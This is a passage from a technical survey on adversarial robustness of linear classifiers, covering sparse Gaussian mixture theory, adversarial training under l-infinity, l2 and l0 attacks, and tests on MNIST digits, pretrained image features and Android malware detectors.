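At smaller budgets, an irrelevant weight stays at zero if its feature's chance correlation with the training errors is below ε. For the squared loss, the largest such correlation is about 1 to 1.25 times the plug-in threshold, √(2 log d/n). At a training budget of 0.097, about 2,000 to 3,100 examples should therefore be enough to keep nearly all the irrelevant weights at zero. Logistic regression needs about 22,000, because its loss is nearly flat on most examples and a few difficult ones determine the correlations.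 These figures are approximate calculations for the running example. With less data, some irrelevant features get nonzero weights, but this does little harm if the weights are few and small.

### What theory guarantees about sparsity

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2025) proves a result for logistic as well as linear regression. It holds the number of features fixed, lets n grow, and allows the training budget to shrink at different rates.

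- If the budget shrinks faster than 1/√n, adversarial training has the same limiting behaviour as ordinary training, and the irrelevant weights do not become exactly zero.
- If it shrinks as 1/√n, each irrelevant weight has a positive probability of being exactly zero in the limit.
- If it shrinks more slowly, the error in the weights also shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, because the penalty distorts them more than sampling noise does.

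They conclude that 1/√n is the right order for recovering sparse weights, and that other ℓp attacks with p between 1 and infinity do not produce exact zeros. They count shrinkage as an error because they aim to estimate the true weights. Some shrinkage is desirable for a classifier that faces a fixed ℓ∞ budget, because the best robust rule also shrinks the weights.

Xie and Huo also propose a two-step version that first fits the model normally, then uses the resulting weights to set a different perturbation size for each feature. With suitable perturbation sizes, this version identifies the relevant features correctly in the limit of infinitely many examples and reduces the distortion of their weights. Their theory does not cover problems with more features than examples.

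Xie and Huo (2024) analyze high-dimensional adversarial training in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, but only for linear regression. They assume that k of the d true weights are nonzero and that no combination of features with most of its weight on a few of them is close to zero across the training data. With a perturbation budget proportional to √((log d)/n), the squared prediction error is then of order k(log d)/n, the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. For k = 10, d = 10,010 and n = 1,000, this rate is about 0.09, whereas d/n is about 10.

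The constants are too large for the theorem to guarantee anything in an example of this size. The bound multiplies the rate by at least 192, and the budget it uses would be about 0.52, over five times the attack budget of 0.097. The rate still shows that the error grows with the number of relevant features and only logarithmically with the total number of features. The same paper shows that perturbing whole groups of features together can improve the bound further if the relevant features come in known groups.

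### When training fits every example

Adversarial training with a small budget can still fit noise when there are more features than examples. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, every positive budget up to some threshold gives the same solution. For ℓ∞ attacks, this solution is the weight vector with the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits every training example exactly. The lasso approaches it only as its penalty goes to zero.

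The expanded formula helps explain the difference. The main penalty on ‖w‖₁ is multiplied by the mean absolute error, so it disappears when the classifier fits every example. Only the much smaller term ε²‖w‖₁² remains. This term still favors a solution with a small ℓ1 norm over one that spreads its weight, and such a solution never needs more nonzero weights than there are examples. But if the outcomes are noisy, some of those weights fit the noise.

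In *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) studied regression with the squared loss. They proved that, as d/n grows without limit, adversarial training by gradient descent against ℓ2 attacks reaches almost zero loss on the attacked training examples, while its loss on new examples approaches that of always predicting zero. They describe the same problem for ℓ∞ attacks with budgets of order 1/√d. In a simulation with 20 examples and 1,000 features, ten of them relevant, the training loss fell towards zero at every attack budget they tried, but the test loss did not.

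To remedy this, they add an explicit penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the adversarial loss. Unlike the penalty that comes from the attack, this one remains when the errors vanish. They prove that the penalised method approaches the lowest possible loss under ℓ2 attacks when the true weights are sparse and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance. The penalty must be at least of order √(k log d/n), so it can shrink as the training set grows.

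For ℓ∞ attacks, the explicit penalty partly duplicates the one adversarial training already contains. Xing and colleagues argue for using both. The explicit penalty prevents overfitting and can be dropped when there is enough data, but the attack penalty must stay because a classifier can minimize the ordinary loss without being robust. When they added a small ℓ1 penalty to adversarial training of a deep network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 rose from 50.3% to 54.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.8%.

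The theorem doesn't cover classification, but Donhauser and colleagues found the same kind of overfitting in classifiers that fitted every attacked example, and a ridge penalty helped there too. An ℓ1 penalty should suit a sparse mixture better, since it can remove irrelevant weights completely.

### Training against ℓ2 attacks

Adversarial training leaves the irrelevant weights in place if it uses ℓ2 attacks. In the sparse mixture, the best ℓ2-robust rule is the same as the optimal rule for clean data, so ℓ2 adversarial training and ordinary training have the same target. With finite data, the penalty from ℓ2 adversarial training acts like the ridge regression penalty.

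*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives equations that predict how the robust loss changes during adversarial training on a two-class Gaussian mixture. The equations apply when training uses each example once and the number of examples grows in proportion to d. In simulations, the loss followed the predicted curve more closely as the number of features increased.

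Sabelli obtains a more explicit result for least-squares regression on a single Gaussian cloud, where ℓ2 adversarial training behaves like ordinary training with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression. The penalty shrinks the weights but does not make the irrelevant ones exactly zero. Even without noise in the outcomes, no constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the best robust ones, although such a rate exists for ordinary least squares.

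ℓ2 training is more useful when the noise differs between directions. Suppose two features have means of 1 and 0.1 and noise variances of 1 and 0.01. They are equally informative, and the optimal rule for clean data gives them weights of 1 and 10. An ℓ2 attacker would exploit the large second weight. At a budget of about 0.13, the best robust rule gives both features the same weight.

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) asks whether a model can learn to make such adjustments on new tasks. Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models, and Kumano studies a simplified version with no nonlinear function in its attention layers. The model receives labelled, unattacked examples from a Gaussian mixture and must classify one more input, which an ℓ2 attacker has perturbed. Each task uses a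 random rotation of the mixture, and the model's parameters stay fixed after pretraining.

Kumano proves that a deep enough model, pretrained on attacked inputs from many tasks, approaches the lowest possible robust error on new tasks. The excess error is at most of order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of pretraining tasks and N is the number of examples per task. If the model is pretrained without attacks, some excess error remains no matter how much data it is given.

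But the gap disappears if the noise has the same variance in every direction, as it does in the sparse mixture. Ordinary pretraining then finds the best ℓ2-robust rule. The random rotations also usually spread the signal over all the coordinates, so the model has no sparsity to exploit. The results therefore don't show that a pretrained transformer would remove irrelevant weights or withstand ℓ∞ attacks.

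Robustness had drawbacks in Kumano's setting as well. In one case in the theory, one example is enough to reach a certain excess clean error, but reaching the same excess robust error takes on the order of √d examples, a gap similar to that of Schmidt and colleagues. In experiments with standard six-layer transformers on pairs of image classes from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

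### When weak features carry information

In the sparse mixture, small weights belong to useless features, so removing them does not lower accuracy. If many weak features are informative, however, removing them does lower accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues made this argument in 2019 with a model in which one feature agrees with the label most of the time and many others each carry a little information.

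The conflict appears when we give each of the 10,000 irrelevant features in the running example a mean of 0.02. Together they raise ‖μ‖₂² from 4.83 to 8.83.

| | All features, weights μ | Only the ten strong features |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Robust error at ℓ∞ budget 0.097 | over 99.9% | 2.9% |

The best robust rule drops the weak features because their means are smaller than the budget. Its clean error is more than nine times the optimal clean error. More data or a better training method can't remove this tradeoff between clean and robust error, because both columns give errors for a learner that already knows μ exactly.

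Whether dropping the weak features is right depends on the measure of risk. An attacker can move each weak feature by almost five times its mean, so that these features then favour the other class. When the optimal rule changes its answer as a result, robust error counts the change as a mistake, but label-preserving risk does not.

Thresholding can also discard informative features when there is no attack. With 1,000 examples, a plug-in weight has a standard error of 0.032, so a feature with a mean of 0.02 is indistinguishable from noise. A learner can still benefit from 10,000 such features together, but only if it keeps their individually unreliable weights.

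### When the attacker changes only a few features

Sparse weights are a disadvantage against an ℓ0 attack, in which the attacker can change a few features by any amount. This kind of attack suits cases such as malware, where changing a few parts of a program is easier than changing every part slightly.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, point out that every linear classifier fails completely against such an attacker. If any weight is nonzero, the attacker can move the corresponding feature far enough to reverse any score, so the robust error is 100%. The paper gives 50%, which is correct only for a rule that always gives the same answer.

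Delgosha and colleagues use a nonlinear classifier with two parts. The first discards features that would do more harm than good under attack. The second multiplies each remaining feature by its weight, removes the b largest and b smallest products, and adds up the rest, where b is the number of features the attacker may change. This removes any extreme values the attacker introduces, and moderate ones can't change the sum by much. They prove that the truncated sum of the attacked input differs from the full sum of the original input by at most 8b times the largest original product.

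Truncation works best when no single feature matters much. If a signal of strength 1 is spread evenly over d features, the bound on the method's error approaches the optimal clean error as d grows, as long as b is small compared with √(d/log d). A strong feature makes the bound worse. When the noise is independent across features, the method is also provably asymptotically optimal. In some cases, there is a sharp threshold at a certain power of d. As d grows, the attack has no effect in the limit if b grows more slowly than this power, and no classifier can beat guessing if b grows faster. The error bound is of little use for moderate d, since one of its terms is still 23% with 10,000 features.

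ℓ∞ and ℓ0 attacks therefore favour opposite kinds of data. The next table keeps the signal strength of the running example, 2.197, and divides it equally among different numbers of features. The last column is for a classifier that truncates one product at each end.

| Features that share the signal | Lowest robust error, ℓ∞ budget 0.097 | Robust error when the attacker changes one feature arbitrarily |
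|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | at least 50% |
| 10 | 2.9% | about 12% |
| 10,000 | 50% | about 1.7% |

The figures in the last column are approximate calculations. With ten features, the attacker's best move is to replace the most favourable product with a very low value. Truncation removes the false value, but it also removes the most favourable remaining product, so the classifier loses its two best products. With 10,000 features, losing two products makes almost no difference.

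## Tests on images, pretrained representations and malware

In the sparse mixture, we know which features are useless, and an attacker can change every feature slightly. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and nobody knows the optimal rule for classifying photographs. An attacker who disguises malware usually changes only a few features of a program. Experiments on real data can therefore show whether useless features cause the fragility of practical classifiers, and whether the dual norm of the weights still predicts the damage from an attack.

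### Two handwritten digits

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The classifier got 1.6% of unperturbed images wrong. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues consider the test fair, even though a change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, because MNIST images are almost purely black and white and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. The original labels therefore remain correct, and the 99% error rate reflects real mistakes.

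The attack changes every pixel by the full 0.25, even pixels that the classifier hardly uses. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes a noisy border in the attack pattern, about three to five pixels wide, where the weights are small but not zero. This border contains between 300 and 460 of the 784 pixels. Handwritten strokes rarely reach the edge of the image, so these pixels are the closest equivalent to irrelevant features.

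Changes to the border pixels cause few of the errors, however. An attack proportional to the weights, which barely changes those pixels, causes nearly the same error rate with less distortion. Tanay and Griffin had also found that the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. The experiment confirms that many small changes add up, but most of the effect comes from informative pixels.

Four years later, in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) trained a linear SVM on the same two digits. Its clean error was 1.8%, and an attack of 0.25 made it misclassify every test image. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this attack was only half as large relative to the brightness range. If we treat the scores of Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier as Gaussian, an attack of that size would have made it misclassify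 only about 54% of images. The SVM was therefore probably more fragile, although the two classifiers were almost equally accurate on clean images.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether random noise can replace attacks in training, using a maxout network (a type of neural network) on all ten digits. The table gives the network's error under the 0.25 attack.

| Training data | Error under attack |
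|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 89.4% |
| Images with +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel at random | 86.2% |
| Images with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% |
| Attacked images | 17.9% |

Random changes mostly cancel in the score, so training on them gives the network little reason to reduce the weights that an attacker exploits.

An ℓ1 penalty worked less well than the linear theory might suggest. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied one to the network's first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but did not improve its accuracy on new images. The researchers explain that the penalty overestimates what an attacker can do to a network with several layers and keeps shrinking the weights even when the margins are already large.

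### How regularisation changes the weights

Experiments by Tanay and Griffin suggest why equally accurate classifiers can differ so much in fragility. They trained linear SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of ridge penalty and measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the difference between the two class averages. When the classes are balanced, that difference is proportional to the plug-in weights.

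The angle was about 4° with the strongest penalty and about 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Below that, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the weights moved into directions in which the images vary little. Smaller perturbations could then change the classifier's answer, and they looked like random noise instead of parts of a digit.

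Even the least regularised SVM put no weight on the roughly 145 directions in which the images do not vary. The earlier analysis of flat directions predicts this for a classifier with a ridge penalty.

Preprocessing can undo the benefit of the penalty. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance, the test error fell to 1.2%, below the 2.7% of their original SVM, but the angle rose to about 86°. A few pixels near the edge of the image now had the largest weights, and altering pixels outside the digit could change the classifier's answer.

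This classifier is highly accurate on real data but depends on pixels that do not matter to a human reader. The mechanism differs from the one in the sparse mixture, where the constructed classifier has thousands of tiny weights. Here, a few very large weights fall on pixels that rarely vary. Rescaling makes these pixels look as variable as the others, so the ridge penalty no longer discourages their use.

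To study noisy pixels directly, Tanay and Griffin returned to their artificial images, in which the left half is noise and the right half is black or white. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so an error of 2.5% was unavoidable. An SVM that allowed some training mistakes had weights within about 3° of the difference of class averages. When the SVM had to fit every training image, its weights were about 87° from that difference, and barely visible perturbations could fool it. The corrupted images had no pattern to learn, so the classifier could fit them only by using their noise. Donhauser and colleagues found the same effect in Gaussian data with correct labels.

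### Front ends that keep only a few coefficients

Marzi and colleagues placed a filter, which they call a sparsifying front end, before the classifier instead of trying to train better weights. The filter works in four steps.

1. A wavelet transform rewrites the image as a list of coefficients, each of which measures a brightness pattern of a certain size at a certain place.
2. The front end keeps the K largest coefficients in absolute value and sets the rest to zero.
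3. It converts the result back into an image.
4. A linear SVM, retrained on images filtered in the same way, classifies it.

An image of a digit has a few large wavelet coefficients, while an ℓ∞ attack makes small changes to many. If the K largest coefficients remain the same ones after the attack, only the part of the perturbation along their K wavelet patterns reaches the classifier. The attack cannot change which coefficients are the K largest when the smallest retained coefficient exceeds 2ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the wavelet patterns.

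Marzi and colleagues proved that, for an image with N coefficients and a classifier with independent random weights, the front end reduces the damage to about K/N of what it would otherwise be if the attacker doesn't know about it. If the attacker does know and aims at the retained patterns, the reduction is weaker by a power of log N, provided each pattern is concentrated on a small part of the image.

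In the experiment, the front end kept 2% of the coefficients.

| | Accuracy without front end | Accuracy with front end |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attacker knows only the classifier's weights | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attacker also knows the front end | 0% | 94.62% |

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of this work, reported similar results for an attack of 0.1. Accuracy was 0.25% without the front end, and 98.37% and 95.37% with it.

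The last row of the table is an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack. The attacker in that test assumed the set of retained coefficients would stay the same, so an attack that deliberately changed it might do more damage. This matters because other researchers later broke many defences that filter the input. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues say their own defence withstood the techniques used against those defences. Much of the later work has aimed at certificates, which prove that no attack of a given size can succeed.

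The front end relies on each digit image being sparse in the wavelet basis. In the mixture, only the difference between the classes is sparse, and every input is full of noise. Keeping the largest 2% of the 10,010 features in the running example would keep about 200, including on average only about 0.5 of the ten relevant features. The rest would be pure noise. Finding the relevant features in the mixture requires a method that compares many examples, such as thresholding the plug-in weights.

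### Do larger images make classifiers more fragile?

Increasing an image's resolution adds inputs, just as adding irrelevant features to the mixture does. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that networks naturally become more vulnerable as the number of inputs d grows.

The argument starts with one neuron connected to all d pixels of an image. The usual initialisation draws each weight at random with variance 1/d, which keeps the typical size of the neuron's output the same for any d. If the weights are Gaussian, their average absolute value is about 0.8/√d. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can shift every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which moves the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 0.8ε√d. That is 22ε for a 28 × 28 image and 157ε for a 196 × 196 image.

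Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same √d growth holds at initialisation for most standard feedforward networks, almost regardless of their architecture. This corrects the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, who predicted growth proportional to d because they did not account for typical weights shrinking as a layer gets more inputs.

They find √d growth for ℓ2 attacks too, because they hold the change per pixel constant, which makes their ℓ2 budget itself grow as √d. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the attack on this neuron would not become stronger as d increases, so the finding does not contradict the error formulas.

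In the experiments, this dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, although training could in principle have removed it. It weakened and eventually vanished only as regularisation increased. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could slightly improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness.

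Other explanations attribute the effect of dimension to the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that robustness is harder to obtain in higher dimensions if the data spread out over all of them. They object that images do not spread out in this way, because neighbouring pixels become more correlated as resolution rises. A higher-resolution image should therefore, if anything, be easier to classify robustly.

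Enlarged images, which Shafahi and colleagues also considered, are the extreme case because the extra pixels are correlated copies of the old ones. For example, we can enlarge a 28 × 28 image by replacing each pixel with a 7 × 7 block of identical pixels.

- A classifier for small images also works on large ones if we first average each block. An attack that changes each large pixel by at most ε changes each average by at most ε, so the large images are no harder to classify robustly.
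- Conversely, an attacker can copy any perturbation of the small image into the blocks. The change per pixel stays the same, so the large images are no easier to classify robustly either.

The lowest possible robust error under ℓ∞ attacks is therefore the same at both sizes. Under ℓ2 attacks, it is the same if the budget becomes seven times as large. This fits Tanay and Griffin's finding that fooling an SVM took about the same change per pixel on small and enlarged digits.

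These facts concern the best possible classifier, not the one that training finds, so they are compatible with the growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed. Differences between identical pixels are flat directions, so gradient descent leaves a linear classifier's random initial weights along them unchanged. On the enlarged images, these weights account for 48/49 of the squared initial weight, and an attacker can use them to move the score by about 155ε. A sufficiently strong ridge penalty removes them, which could be why regularisation weakened the effect in real networks. This calculation covers only a single linear layer, so it is only a plausible explanation for deep networks.

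| Extra inputs | Which assumption of the mixture holds? | Consequence under ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features in the sparse mixture | All of them | More fragile if the classifier gives the new features weight |
| Exact copies of existing pixels | The copies add no information, but their noise is not independent | No change for the best classifier, but leftover initial weights can make a trained one more fragile |
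| Finer detail in real photographs | Usually neither independent noise nor exact copies | Depends on the detail and on training |

The photographs of dogs and churches that Haldar and colleagues used belong in the last row. Their networks became more vulnerable at higher resolution, although the images occupied hardly any more dimensions. This also suggests that the vulnerability came from the classifiers rather than the data.

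### A Gaussian result that fails on photographs

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, describes a result that holds in the Gaussian model but not for images. It concerns adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets so large that the perturbed inputs appear to belong to the wrong class.

In Hayes's mixture, every feature is relevant and has a positive mean m. He trained linear classifiers on a linear loss, which rewards large margins. For a training budget ε above m, the average gradient step raises a negative weight by an amount proportional to ε + m and lowers a positive weight by an amount proportional to ε − m. Negative weights therefore rise faster than positive weights fall, so weights spend more time above zero than below it. We can work out the share of time above zero by balancing the two movements, which gives (ε + m)/(2ε). This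 is 83% at a budget of 1.5m and 55% at 10m.

A majority of correct signs is enough for accurate classification when there are many informative features. Hayes used 100 features with a mean of 1 and noise of 1. At training budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4, the classifiers reached perfect accuracy on unperturbed test data after about ten passes through the training set. At a budget of 10, accuracy averaged 80–90% with the linear and cross-entropy losses, but swung between 0% and 100% during training with the hinge loss.

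Hayes then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks. At budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, its accuracy never rose above 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. He concludes that researchers should be careful about applying findings from simple Gaussian models to real data.

The warning is reasonable, but the experiment changes both the data and the classifier, so it doesn't show which one matters. Training a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 with the same budgets would have helped separate their effects.

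The Gaussian result also depends on training not converging. When ε exceeds m, the weights that minimise the average linear loss under attack are all zero, and a classifier with zero weights can't tell the classes apart. The accuracy comes from small fluctuations around zero that persist because the step size is fixed. We can infer little from this about the robust rule derived earlier, which also drops every feature weaker than the budget.

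Hayes's proposition that any classifier with positive weights achieves the lowest possible clean error is wrong as stated. By the exact formula, the weights must be a positive multiple of μ. In his 100-feature mixture, a classifier with nearly all its weight on one feature would misclassify about 16% of inputs, while the optimal rule would misclassify almost none. The experiments still work because the learned weights are spread evenly enough across the features for the classifier to benefit from their strong combined signal.

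### Gaussian mixtures in pretrained representations

Raw pixels are far from Gaussian, but a pretrained network can turn an image into a shorter list of features that may be closer. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses such features to certify robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

They start with FARE-4, an image encoder based on CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They freeze it and train additional layers that reduce its output to 128 features. The training loss pushes the features of each class into a separate, roughly round cloud. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it also penalises departures from a Gaussian shape. They then fit one Gaussian to each class and assign a new image to the class whose Gaussian matches it best, adjusting for how common each class is. Because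 the covariances can differ between classes, the boundaries are generally curved.

For each image, a formula gives a distance in feature space within which the classifier's answer can't change. In the two-class mixture with the same spherical noise in both classes, this distance is |μᵀx|/‖μ‖₂, exactly the ℓ2 distance from x to the optimal rule's boundary. Emmanouilidis and colleagues turn it into a guarantee for pixels by dividing it by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the most that the encoder can stretch a small change near that image.

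Certified accuracy is the share of images that a method classifies correctly and guarantees to classify the same way under any perturbation up to a given length. The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column shows, for each length, the largest amount by which these values can all change at once without exceeding that length.

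| ℓ2 length | Certified accuracy | Best earlier method compared | ℓ∞ change covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 90.14% | 86.2% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% | 1.2/255 |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% | 2.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% | 4.6/255 |

On ImageNet, the new method's certified accuracy was 45.7% at a length of 1 and 31.1% at a length of 2. The best method in the comparison, which first cleans the image with a diffusion model, reached 67.0% and 42.2%. It took about 36 minutes per image, while the new method took 2.7 minutes.

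The method estimates the Lipschitz constant by sampling, so the "certified" distances are not guaranteed. If the estimate is too low for some image, the stated distance is too large and an attack within that distance could succeed.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues tested whether the features are Gaussian using Mardia's test, which checks whether a dataset's skewness and tails match those of a Gaussian. They report that every class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed. The average scores were 0.027 and 0.014, respectively, but they do not explain whether these are test statistics or p-values. If they are p-values, they fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 and would be evidence against a Gaussian fit.

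Their theory requires a stronger condition than passing this test. It measures the mismatch between the true feature distribution and the fitted mixture by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical. A divergence of κ can reduce certified accuracy by at most √(κ/2), which is 10 percentage points for κ = 0.02 and 50 points for κ = 0.5. The bound guarantees nothing once κ reaches 2. Emmanouilidis and colleagues do not report κ for either dataset, so we can't tell how much accuracy the bound guarantees in practice.

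The good fit is also partly due to training the last layers to produce Gaussian clouds. The results show that a network can learn features for which a Gaussian classifier works well, not that pretrained features naturally follow a Gaussian mixture.

This work tests a different part of the theory from the digit experiments. The attacker here changes pixels, which affect the 128 features only through the encoder, while the attacker in the sparse mixture changes the classifier's inputs directly. Most of the mixture's features are useless for telling the classes apart, whereas these layers learn features that separate them. The work's guarantees are for ℓ2 attacks and, as the last column of the table shows, cover only small ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ∞ change covered by a given ℓ2 length shrinks as images grow. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 length of 2 covers a change of only about 1.3/255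 per value.

### Android malware and evenly spread weights

For images under ℓ∞ attacks, the theory favours classifiers with a small ℓ1 norm, which concentrate their weight on a few features. For malware detection, the advice is the opposite, to spread the weight over many features. A detector may represent an app by thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission, but an attacker can realistically change only some of them because the malware has to keep working.

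In the Gaussian model, an attacker who can change even one feature without limit defeats every linear classifier. A binary feature is less dangerous because changing it moves the score by no more than the size of its weight. An attacker who can change b features can move the score by at most the sum of the b largest absolute weights. For b = 1, this bound is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, the dual of the ℓ1 norm. Choosing the norm to match the attack therefore means limiting the largest weight, which spreads the total weight over many features.

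In 2017, Demontis and colleagues tested this idea on linear detectors of Android malware and found that detectors with evenly spread weights resisted such attacks better than those with sparse weights. The result supports the rule on real data, in a setting where the rule favors evenly spread weights instead of the sparse weights it favors for images.

Suppose that two detectors give the same malicious app a score of 10 and raise an alarm at any score above 5. One relies on 10 features with a weight of 1 each, and the other on 100 features with a weight of 0.1 each. An attacker would have to change at least 5 features to evade the first detector and at least 50 to evade the second.

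The second detector has this advantage only because all 100 features indicate malware. Spreading weight over uninformative features does not help, as the constructed classifier's results under ℓ1 attacks showed.
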